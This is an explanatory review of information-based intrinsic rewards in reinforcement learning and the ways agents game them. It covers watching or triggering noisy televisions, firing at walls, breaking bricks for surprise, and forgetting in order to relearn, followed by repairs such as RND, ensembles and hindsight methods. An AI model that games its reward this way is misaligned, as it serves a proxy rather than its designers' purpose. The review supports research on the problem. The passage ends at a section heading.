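# How agents rewarded for information gain can manufacture surprise and uncertainty

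## What are information rewards, and what counts as gaming them?

An information reward is based on how an experience affects a learning agent's predictions or beliefs, whether or not the experience helps with any task. Jürgen Schmidhuber and other computer scientists have built such rewards into artificial agents since 1990, mainly to make them explore. Neuroscientists use the same quantities to model curiosity in people and animals. But an agent can often increase the reward without learning anything its designer wanted it to learn.

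Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) describe the basic loop in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. At each time step, the agent picks an action in its current state according to its policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The environment returns a new state and a number, the reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

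Many agents also have a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe after each action. When the observation arrives, the agent corrects the model. A Bayesian agent does this exactly. It holds a probability for every hypothesis $\theta$ about how the world works, and multiplies each one by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation. A neural network makes a rougher correction by adjusting its weights to reduce the prediction error.

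The loop works well when reward comes often. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard hard case, the player moves through rooms full of keys, doors and torches, and scores only on picking up an object or reaching an exit. An agent that starts out with more or less random moves almost never strings together the right sequence, so it finds no reward and training has nothing to strengthen. Designers can scatter small rewards along the route by hand, but Aubret and colleagues point out that this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong in unexpected ways. The alternative is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent computes from its own experience or beliefs. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add it to the task reward at every step:

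$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \eta\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}.$$

The weight $\eta$ sets how much the bonus counts, and the designer may shrink it as training goes on.

### Four formulas

Surprise is the simplest intrinsic reward to compute. Write $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen and done up to time $t$, including its current state $s_t$. The world model gave the next state $s_{t+1}$ some probability, and the reward is minus the logarithm of it:

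$$r_{\text{surprise}} = -\log p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t).$$

Surprise is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An agent rewarded for surprise earns nothing for an event that was certain, 1 bit for an event with a one-in-two chance, and 10 bits for an event with a one-in-1,024 chance. The average surprise of a probability distribution is its entropy. For camera images, designers usually replace surprise with prediction error, the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. If the model assigns probabilities using a bell curve of fixed width centered on its prediction, surprise and prediction error differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

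Information gain measures how far the observation moved the agent's beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

$$r_{\text{gain}} = \sum_\theta p(\theta\mid h_{t+1})\,\log\frac{p(\theta\mid h_{t+1})}{p(\theta\mid h_t)}.$$

If no hypothesis gains or loses probability, the sum is zero, even if the observation was very improbable. *VIME* (2016) applied this reward to neural networks. It uses a network whose weights are probability distributions and rewards the agent for how much those distributions shift. The method takes a lot of compute because the agent has to update the model on every new transition to calculate its reward.

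Learning progress drops the distribution over hypotheses and looks only at performance. With $\hat\theta_t$ for the world model's parameters before it trains on the new observation and $\hat\theta_{t+1}$ for those after,

$$r_{\text{progress}} = \log p_{\hat\theta_{t+1}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log p_{\hat\theta_t}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives this version of Schmidhuber's original 1991 proposal. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) lists other rewards, for the reduction in a model's error and for the error's rate of change, along with cruder measures such as how much the model's weights changed.

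Compression progress is Schmidhuber's later and more ambitious version, which he set out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). The agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for a shorter encoding of it. Let $L(h;c)$ be the number of bits that compressor $c$ needs for history $h$. When the agent replaces an old compressor with a better one, it earns the bits saved:

$$r_{\text{compression}} = L(h_{t+1};c_{\text{old}}) - L(h_{t+1};c_{\text{new}}).$$

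Both compressors must be tested on the same history, because otherwise the growth of the history would hide the difference between them. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) explains that a full account also includes the size of the compressor, by adding the bits that describe the model to the bits that encode the data given the model. If the model's bits were left out, an agent could "compress" its past by copying it into the compressor. Schmidhuber's two test cases are an agent in a dark room, which is perfectly predictable, and an agent in front of white noise, which is perfectly unpredictable. Neither agent gets a reward, because neither history has a shorter description left to find.

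Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat information gain, learning progress and compression progress as closely related, though none includes the others. All three reward the agent for a change in what it knows, whereas surprise rewards it for not knowing, and this difference causes most of the problems.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can fail to predict an observation because it has too little data, or because the world is random at that point. More data would remove the reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty. No amount of data would remove the irreducible (or aleatoric) part. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that, for an exactly Bayesian world model, expected surprise is the sum of the two:

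$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{surprise}}] = \underbrace{I(s_{t+1};\theta\mid h_t,a_t)}_{\text{expected information gain}} + \underbrace{H(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,\theta)}_{\text{irreducible entropy}}.$$

The term $I$ is the mutual information between the next state and the unknown rules, which is the information gain averaged over what the agent might see. The term $H$ is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the rules. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore receives its information gain plus an extra reward for randomness, which does not run out. Researchers use the term "noisy TV" for any endless source of unpredictable observations that holds such an agent's attention.

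Whether a process is noise depends partly on the observer. A coin toss is mechanical, so an agent with a fast enough camera might predict it, but it is noise to an agent that sees only heads or tails.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose an agent watches someone flip a coin and knows nothing about its bias: every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Before the first flip the agent gives heads a probability of one half, so its expected surprise is 1 bit. How much of that is information about the bias? Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, compute such quantities as the entropy of the agent's prediction minus the average entropy it would face if it knew the rules. Averaged over all biases, the entropy of a single flip is $1/(2\ln 2) \approx 0.72$ bits, so the expected gain is

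$$1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

Now let the coin be fair and let the flips come out evenly. The next flip is then worth, in bits:

| Flips so far | Expected surprise | Expected information gain about the bias | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 10 (5 heads) | 1 | 0.058 | 0.11 |
| 100 (50 heads) | 1 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 (500 heads) | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |

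Surprise stays the same, while information gain and learning progress fall roughly tenfold for every tenfold increase in data. Compression progress is zero throughout, since a sequence of fair flips has no shorter description than the flips themselves. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten does allow compression progress. Recording a thousand flips one by one takes 1,000 bits, but an agent that discovers the bias can encode them in about 470 bits, plus a few for the bias itself. The agent is rewarded for saving more than 500 bits when it discovers the bias, and further flips earn it almost nothing.

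Caron and colleagues proved more generally that bonuses for information gain fade to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment behaves, whereas a bonus for prediction error need not. However, this fading can make the agent stop exploring too early. Kandemir and Çelikok show that the expected information gain about a transition shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ after $n$ visits, while the error in the agent's estimate of an action's value shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For any fixed weight on the bonus, they construct a problem with four states and two actions in which the agent has at least a one-in-24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action after an unlucky start, because the bonus has become too small to make it try that action again.

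### Information about the rules and information about the state

The calculation above concerned the coin's bias, which is a fixed rule. An agent can also be uncertain about something that keeps changing, such as which face is currently up. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a cup of tea. Wondering whether this cup has milk in it is uncertainty about a state, and wondering what milky tea tastes like is uncertainty about a rule. The paper uses active inference, a neuroscience theory in which a single objective drives both perception and action. That objective contains a term for each kind of information gain, which *Planning and navigation as active inference* labels "novelty" for the rules and "salience" for the hidden state.

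An agent rewarded for information about the state can keep receiving reward from random events. Suppose a fair coin is hidden under a cup after each flip, and the agent is rewarded for what it learns about the hidden face. Lifting the cup yields 1 bit on the thousandth flip, just as on the first, because each flip produces a new outcome to learn. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calculates that a fair die yields $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ nats per throw, with no decline. Kandemir and Çelikok give the general rule that when the agent observes the state perfectly, its expected information gain about the state equals the entropy of its prediction. With experience, this approaches the entropy of the true transition, which is zero only if the world is deterministic. Under perfect observation, then, a reward for information about the state is a reward for surprise.

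Some trained agents do receive such a bonus. In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) reward agents according to how much seeing the next state changes the world model's probabilities for an internal summary of that state. They argue that a random transition carries no new information and so brings little reward, and their agents did perform well in tests with random transitions. Belikov's die suggests that the formula alone cannot guarantee this. If the internal summary records which face came up, each throw should bring the full bonus, so the low reward for randomness presumably depends on what the summary leaves out.

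### What counts as gaming

Gaming an information reward means raising it in ways that don't serve the designer's purpose for it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses a narrower notion, reward hacking, which applies when an agent's final behaviour maximises the combined task and information reward at the expense of the task reward. Under this definition, an agent that lingers in front of a flickering screen early in training but later masters the task has not hacked its reward. This standard is sensible when there is a task, but many curiosity experiments have none. Mazzaglia and colleagues, for example, set the weight on external reward to zero, so their agents could fail only at exploring.

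Whether an agent is gaming an information reward depends on what its designer wanted. An agent that reads through an enormous telephone directory gains real information from every page. If the designer wanted a complete model of the world, the agent is doing what was intended. If the designer wanted it to finish *Montezuma's Revenge*, the same reading is gaming, because the knowledge has no value of information, meaning it doesn't improve any decision that matters to the game. Staring at noise serves neither purpose, so it counts as gaming in both cases.

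Ordinary training can produce gaming in an agent that has no understanding of the bonus and need not even represent it. The algorithm makes an action more probable when reward follows it. If a policy happens to turn towards a flickering screen and the bonus jumps, training strengthens the turn, and eventually the policy goes to the screen and stays there. Other agents model how the bonus arises and pick actions because they predict those actions will raise it. The ideal Bayesian agents in the theoretical literature do this by construction, since they calculate the expected information gain of every available plan and follow the best one. Caron and colleagues' agents are somewhere in between, because they plan ahead in a learned world model with the information bonus as part of the score. Such an agent could head for a source of bonus it has never visited, without understanding that a designer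 chose the formula or why.

An agent that pursues the bonus and a policy that was merely reinforced by it can behave identically. One way to tell them apart is to add a richer source of bonus and announce it in a form the agent can read. An agent that pursues the bonus should switch at once, whereas a merely reinforced policy would have to find the new source by chance and train on it. Because of this difference, a theorem about an ideal planner does not establish that a trained network would ever find the same trick, and a network's failure to find it is weak evidence that a more capable planner would miss it too.

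An agent has four main ways to raise an information reward without learning anything useful. It can watch noise, staying near observations that no amount of data will make predictable. It can cause noise by making its surroundings more random. It can create new unknowns, for instance by hiding a random number from itself and then looking it up. Or it can forget, losing or damaging what its world model contained to collect the reward for learning it again.

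## Why does a reward for surprise lead an agent to seek and cause randomness?

A reward for surprise shrinks as the agent learns, as its designers expect, except for the part that comes from randomness. When the agent first enters a room, it predicts badly, gets a large bonus and trains its world model on what it saw. By the tenth visit it predicts well and the bonus is small, so it gets more reward elsewhere. Eventually the bonus from randomness exceeds any the agent could get from what is left to explore.

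### What a perfect world model still cannot predict

For an exactly Bayesian world model, expected surprise is information gain plus irreducible entropy. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar identity that holds for any model. With $p$ for the true distribution of the next state after some action, and $q$ for the world model's prediction of it,

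$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[-\log q(s_{t+1})\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p).$$

The first term is the divergence of the true distribution $p$ from the model $q$, and training shrinks it. When $q=p$, this term is zero and the agent's expected reward at each step is the entropy $H(p)$. An agent with nothing left to learn therefore ranks places by how random they are.

The agent then gets no reward in a corridor, but it gets $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits each time a television jumps to one of 30 equally likely channels. The best plan is to walk to the strongest source of randomness and stay there, although discounting can make a weaker source nearby better than a stronger one far away. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no reward during the walk, the agent gains by leaving one source for another twice as strong only if the second is at most 68 steps away.

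Squared prediction error, the usual stand-in for surprise, changes what the agent seeks. The guess that minimizes this error for a random image is the average of the possible images, and the average error that remains is the variance. Suppose a screen's pixels range from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Static, with every pixel drawn independently and uniformly, has an entropy of 8 bits per pixel and leaves an average squared error of about 5,460 per pixel. A screen that flips at random between all black and all white has an entropy of only 1 bit in total but leaves an error of about 16,260 per pixel. An agent rewarded for surprise under an accurate model would therefore choose the static, while an agent rewarded for squared error would choose the flipping screen.

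Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, used squared error to train a network to predict the second of two handwritten digits from the first. If the first digit was a 0, the second was the identical image, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. The network could not reduce its error on the random pairs, so these kept producing a much larger bonus than the identical pairs.

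Achiam and Sastry recognized this problem but thought it might not matter in practice. They argued that the bonus has most of its effect early in training, long before the model is perfect. If the agent finds the task reward before only the entropy part of the bonus remains, it should never start seeking noise. Their surprise bonus did well on all their simulated robot tasks, and better overall than a bonus for learning progress. But those tasks had deterministic dynamics, so there was no noise for the agent to find.

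### The problem in 1991

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, received a reward proportional to the world model's prediction error. By 1991 he had switched to rewarding learning progress (Schmidhuber, 2010). *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains why. The controller was meant to get "bored" once the model had learned a situation. But in a non-deterministic environment, he wrote, the controller will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable and collect reward even though the model can't be expected to improve. He added that a related problem arises where parts of an environment follow rules that are merely very hard to learn, because these also keep the error high.

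A test of the learning-progress reward used a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The test did not include the older agent, which was rewarded for raw error, so the claim that randomness traps that agent remained a theoretical argument. The standard demonstration of the trap came almost three decades later.

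### Predicting only what the agent controls

Raw prediction error came back in the meantime because it is easy to compute. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) knew Schmidhuber's objection and his alternative, learning progress, but held that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent predicts.

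Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of each leaf. They sort everything that can change an observation into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it can't control that don't affect it, such as the leaves. They wanted features that represent the first two kinds and leave out the third.

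To get them, they train a network on what they call inverse dynamics. An encoder $\phi$ turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and a second network looks at $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$ and guesses which action the agent took in between. Leaves don't help with the guess, so the encoder has no incentive to represent them. A forward model $f$ then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the agent's bonus is its error:

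$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\| f(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\|^2 .$$

If the encoding omits the leaves, their movement adds nothing to this error. Pathak and colleagues concluded that the agent would get no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states.

That conclusion holds only for noise the agent doesn't cause. Suppose one of the agent's actions is pressing a button that switches a television to a random channel. To infer that the agent pressed the button, the second network has to detect that the picture changed, which it can do only if the encoder gives different pictures different features. So the same training that discards the leaves makes the encoder keep the picture. The forward model receives the button press as input but can't predict which picture will come up, so its error stays high however long it trains.

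Agents of this kind usually see several recent frames at once, so an encoder could in principle avoid this problem by recording only that the picture has changed, which is perfectly predictable from the button press. The training objective allows this solution but doesn't favor it, because an encoder that keeps the whole picture predicts the action equally well.

An agent also learns to press a noise-making button more easily than to seek out a distant flickering screen. The bonus arrives one step after the press, so training can readily strengthen the right action. To get the bonus from the screen, the agent has to learn a whole route.

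### The maze with a television

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) directly tested the weak point of the inverse-dynamics method, and some of the method's developers worked on the study. Most of the study reports success. The researchers trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and the agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers saw no noise-seeking in the games and had to design an environment to produce it.

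Burda and colleagues started with a maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. When trained on this reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With the curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. They tested both inverse-dynamics features and random features, which come from an encoder with fixed random weights and so aren't trained to filter anything out.

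They report that the television "drastically" slowed learning with both kinds of feature, but they don't give a figure for the slowdown. They also report that the agents sometimes learn to reach the goal consistently if training goes on long enough. Their curves are by default averages of three runs, so they don't show how often this happens. A plausible explanation is that these agents were also earning the task reward, which could compete with the reward for changing channels once a run had stumbled on the goal a few times.

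Burda and colleagues showed that a source of randomness under the agent's control can badly delay learning, even with features designed to ignore irrelevant noise. Their experiment used a television that changed channel when the agent acted, and some of their agents eventually got past it. Later accounts are more dramatic than the experiment. For example, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a proposal for rewarding cumulative progress, describes their agent as staring forever at a screen of white noise.

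### Agents that fire at walls

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) ran into the problem in the same year without building a trap. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, they trained agents to find goals in randomly generated 3D mazes. They compared a standard learning algorithm without a bonus, the same algorithm with Pathak and colleagues' surprise bonus, and their own method, which rewards the agent for observations it could not have reached in a few steps from anything in its memory. The simulator's standard actions included firing a gadget, which did not help with the task. On the harder mazes, the agent with the surprise bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition.

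The firing got worse when the task reward was removed. Savinov and colleagues scored each agent by how many cells of the maze it visited. The surprise-rewarded agent scored 72, less than half the 191 scored by an agent with no reward of any kind. Their own method scored 475. When they took away the firing action, the surprise-rewarded agent's score rose only to 87. From videos, they guessed that it was staying close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the whole view and makes the next image hard to predict.

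Neither the shots nor the walls are strictly random. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the result of firing at a wall should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it apparently requires more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. The agent's reward therefore comes from the first term of the identity above, the model's own error, which should have shrunk but didn't. Burda and colleagues had warned that a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or a restricted view of the world can each trap an agent in the same way as true randomness. Removing every random device from the environment would therefore not be enough, which makes this a harder problem for a designer than the one the entropy argument describes.

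The training curves also bear on Achiam and Sastry's hope that an agent will find the task reward before noise takes over. The surprise-rewarded agent's coverage of the maze rose at first and then declined. Savinov and colleagues ask what happens if coverage peaks before the agent has found its first task reward. The bonus would then stop helping the agent explore too soon, and the agent would be firing at walls with no task reward yet to draw it away.

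They also tried televisions, covering the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random images. In some versions the image changed at every step, and in others only when the agent used a special action. Each goal reached was worth 10 points, and the scores below are averages over 30 runs:

| What the corner of the screen shows | No bonus | Surprise bonus | Memory-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
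| Nothing added | 27.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| Static that changes at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 | 18.7 |
| Static that changes when the agent acts | 9.8 | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| One of 3 pictures, changed by the agent | 11.5 | 10.0 | 19.8 |
| One of 10 pictures, changed by the agent | 10.9 | 10.5 | 15.3 |
| One of 30 pictures, changed by the agent | 8.5 | 6.9 | 13.1 |

Most of the surprise-rewarded agent's large drop in score must come from something other than chasing surprise, because the agent with no bonus, which can't be chasing surprise, also loses more than half its score. The main cause is probably the difficulty of learning from images that are one quarter noise.

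The table also doesn't support the idea that noise is more harmful when the agent controls it, since the surprise-rewarded agent scored 7.7 with static it couldn't stop and 7.6 with static it could trigger. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because static that is always in view adds the same expected bonus to every action. It therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer any action, whether or not the agent's features screen the static out. To test the screening properly, Savinov and colleagues would have needed a noise source that the agent can walk away from.

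Mavor-Parker and colleagues give cleaner evidence of attraction to randomness. They counted the distinct states that agents visited in small grid worlds of four or six rooms. Without a television, agents with a bonus for squared error explored more than agents with no bonus. When they added a television that the agent could trigger, agents with the same bonus no longer explored to any significant extent.

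### Do agents break things to be surprised?

The entropy argument also implies that a reward for surprise gives an agent a reason to turn an orderly situation into a disorderly one if it can, which is more worrying than staring at screens. For example, a tower of blocks is predictable while it stands, but where the pieces will land if it falls is not. The agent could create surprise by knocking the tower over, without needing a television to supply the randomness.

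Evidence that trained agents do this is thin. The wall-firing agents come closest. They keep firing at the maze because they can't predict what each shot will look like, but they do no lasting damage. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity alone in the game *Breakout*, and it learned to knock out bricks with a ball. They suggest that each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks and so a less predictable game, and that the agent avoids losing because a loss restores the familiar full wall. If they are right, the agent breaks bricks for the sake of surprise, and this looked like skill because breaking bricks is the aim of the game. In *Pong*, the curious agents maximised the number of bounces, regardless of the score. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator failed and began cycling randomly through background colours. The agents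 caused this randomness by prolonging the rallies, but nothing indicates that they sought it, and the colour changes wrecked their policy.

A reward for surprise can lead an agent to collect things as well as scatter them. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) describes an agent in a bare square room with one or two simple solid objects. It learned to predict its own movement, then to approach the objects, and then to gather both and play with them together, presumably because two objects in contact are harder to predict than one. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a coding agent that spent 30 hours throwing and stacking blocks on a simulated island. Its designers had asked it to be curious but gave it no reward for surprise, so its behavior is weak evidence of what such a reward produces.

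### Are people attracted to randomness too?

Researchers have often assumed that people would get bored with a noisy television. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, using a maze of images. A participant sees an image with three disks under it, and clicking a disk leads to another image. Six images form a path to the goal, and two more are traps that send the participant back to the start of the path. At the fourth image on the path, one disk leads into a set of 50 images. Within this set, two of the three disks under each image lead to another random image in the set, and the third always leads back out.

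Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters had set the odds so that each person would find the same one every time. That goal paid 2 francs for some people and 3 or 4 for others. The analysis covered 57 people.

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more of their time among the random images. Those whose goal paid 2 francs kept returning to them in later rounds, and their searches got no shorter between the second round and the fifth. They had a reason to keep looking, since two better goals remained. The people who had already found the 4-franc goal are a better test, because they had nothing to gain. They spent less time among the random images, but some still went there. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because afterwards 30 of the 57 could draw the whole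 path from the traps to the last image before the goal.

Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of steps in the later rounds, on the grounds that they weren't paying attention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If any of them were absorbed in the random images, excluding them removed the clearest cases of the effect and may have hidden part of it.

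The team then fitted learning algorithms to people's choices, each with a different intrinsic reward. Novelty, meaning how rarely a person has seen an image so far, described the choices best, ahead of information gain, which came second, and surprise. In the final round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing. The model has about 30 parameters, and the team presents it as a summary of behaviour that may not match the real mental process. But *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier experiment by the same group, similarly found that people headed for places they had rarely visited even when they were certain how to get there.

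The random images in this maze are both unpredictable and rare, and each stays rare for a long time because the visits are spread across fifty of them. If there were only three, a person who seeks novelty should soon tire of them, but an agent rewarded for surprise would keep getting its bonus at every jump.

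## Which repairs keep a trained agent away from noise?

Several of the researchers who put the television in the maze also developed a widely used repair that relies on the difference between novelty and surprise. Others have since tried to separate noise from learnable events more directly. Several methods that seemed immune to noise when they were introduced have failed later tests.

### Rewarding novelty

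*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) stopped asking the agent to predict what comes next. The method, RND for short, uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation $o$ into a list of numbers $g(o)$. The other, $f$, learns to produce the same numbers from the same observation, and the bonus is its error:

$$r_t=\|f(o_{t+1})-g(o_{t+1})\|^2.$$

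Because $g$ involves no randomness, each observation has one right answer, and training can in principle remove all of the error. The error is small for observations like those the agent has often seen, so the bonus works as a rough measure of novelty. An agent facing a television with 30 channels should get little bonus from watching it once it has seen each channel enough times. According to *HAC Explore* (2021), RND had achieved state-of-the-art results on *Montezuma's Revenge* and similar games.

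Static is harder, because almost every image of static is new. A screen of 200 black or white pixels can show about $10^{60}$ different pictures. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Vin Bhaskara and Haicheng Wang put an agent on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, which the world model could learn, while each cell in the right half showed 200 new random pixels on every visit. The agent spent 53% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half when RND received the agent's position as input, but 1.3% when RND received the picture instead.

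Noise that the agent can trigger causes the same problem. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, also tested RND in their grid worlds, where it explored well without the noisy television and poorly with it.

### Rewarding disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained several world models at once and set the agent's bonus to the variance among their predictions. The predictions differ in unfamiliar situations, so the agent earns a bonus for exploring them. On noise, every model should eventually predict the average image, so the variance and the bonus fall to zero.

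A simple calculation shows how fast the models' estimates could converge. The pixels of the uniform static described earlier have a variance of about 5,460. If each model estimates a pixel's average brightness from its own $n$ images, the variance among the estimates is $5{,}460/n$, or about 55 after 100 images and 5.5 after 1,000. The main drawback seems to be the ensemble's size. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used an ensemble with 26.47 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for a single dynamics model.

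Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that ensembles kept agents away from the television in grid worlds, but not in the video games *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, where an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. RND failed there too. In *Mario*, ensembles did even worse when random pixels replaced the photographs. The researchers suggest that both methods estimate reducible uncertainty poorly when the trap contains many new images. One likely reason is that the noisy image also becomes the input for the next prediction. No model in the ensemble has trained on anything close to that input, so the models' predictions may differ even when the next frame is easy to predict.

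*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) also points out that the models in an ensemble often converge too early on the same outputs, which would end the bonus while there is still something to learn.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed agents whose world model also predicts its own irreducible error. They call them aleatoric mapping agents, or AMAs. For each pixel $i$ of the next observation, the network outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

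$$r_t=\sum_i\left[(s_i-\mu_i)^2-w\,\sigma_i^2\right].$$

The network trains to minimize

$$\sum_i\left[\frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}+\lambda\log\sigma_i^2\right].$$

The first term falls if the predicted variance is large where the errors are large, and the second keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. For a pixel whose average squared error is $e$, the minimum is at $\sigma_i^2=e/\lambda$. Substituting this into the bonus gives an average reward for noise of $e(1-w/\lambda)$, which is zero if $w=\lambda$, negative if $w$ is larger, and positive if $w$ is smaller. For the video games, the researchers chose $\lambda=1$ and $w=2$ to penalize noise.

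AMAs did better in both games than RND, ensembles, raw prediction error and inverse-dynamics features when the television was present, but RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than AMAs without it. The results also depended heavily on the settings. In *Mario*, with $\lambda$ raised to 10, which makes noise rewarding by the formula above, the agent's greatest distance fell from 1,092 without the television to 451 with it. In the grid worlds, $w=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$ gave 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 reduced these to 85 and 5.

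The agent should have earned no bonus from noise in that last case, according to the formula. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the sparse observations in the grid worlds make the network predict too little variance. They also clipped the bonus there, setting negative values to zero. Clipping can reward noise even if the variance estimate is right, because the agent gets a bonus when the error is above its average but no penalty when it is below.

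They also found a natural noisy television in *Bank Heist*, a game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes. Whenever the car leaves a maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics features, trained on its bonus alone, kept entering and leaving mazes while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it couldn't predict either. Subtracting the predicted variance stopped this loop. Of five AMAs that predicted raw pixels, two explored well, two extremely well, and one stopped exploring.

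The method did less well in later tests. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) repeated the experiment with pairs of handwritten digits. The AMA's bonus took about 400 training steps to fade, and until then it would have drawn an agent towards random pairs over identical ones. In a control task where the agent could trigger noise, AMAs explored less than RND.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

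Jarrett and colleagues argue that an agent should measure how well it can explain an outcome in hindsight. Their example is someone who bets on a six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but afterwards it's clear that the die showed a number from one to five, and anyone who knows the rules can work out the loss from that.

Their method trains one network to look at the state $x_t$, the action $a_t$ and the outcome $x_{t+1}$, and to produce a list of numbers $z$ that should contain only what was random. A second network, $f$, then reconstructs the outcome. With $c$ as a weight, the bonus is on average

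$$r_t=c\,\|x_{t+1}-f(x_t,a_t,z)\|^2+I(x_t,a_t;z).$$

The second term measures how much information $z$ contains about the state and the action. Without it, the first network could copy the whole outcome into $z$, and reconstruction would be perfect even for events the agent had never learned to predict. Jarrett and colleagues proved that if the networks can represent their best settings and reach them, the bonus falls to zero everywhere the agent goes.

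They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a strong agent whose bonus is its error in predicting learned features of future observations. One version of a small maze added random pixels whenever the agent did nothing, and BYOL-Explore soon chose to do nothing repeatedly. RND also did much worse, but the agent with hindsight explored as well as it had without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they added randomness by having the game sometimes repeat the previous action. Trained on its bonus alone, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, whereas the agent with hindsight explored most of the rooms. These results come from three runs per condition.

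Their good scores in *Bank Heist* are weaker evidence, because a high score in this game doesn't show that an agent has escaped the noise. In an earlier draft of their paper, Mavor-Parker and colleagues reported that an agent's score rose as it fell into the trap, because banks sometimes reappeared right on top of the car.

The method depends on estimating how much $z$ reveals about the state and action, and the practical estimate can be too low. $z$ can then include learnable facts, which removes the reward for learning them. In the experiments, $z$ held 256 numbers, and noise too complex to fit into them would leave a reconstruction error that keeps generating reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* and *Curiosity-Critic* both leave this method out of their comparisons, so they don't show how it compares with newer ones.

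### Remembering past surprises

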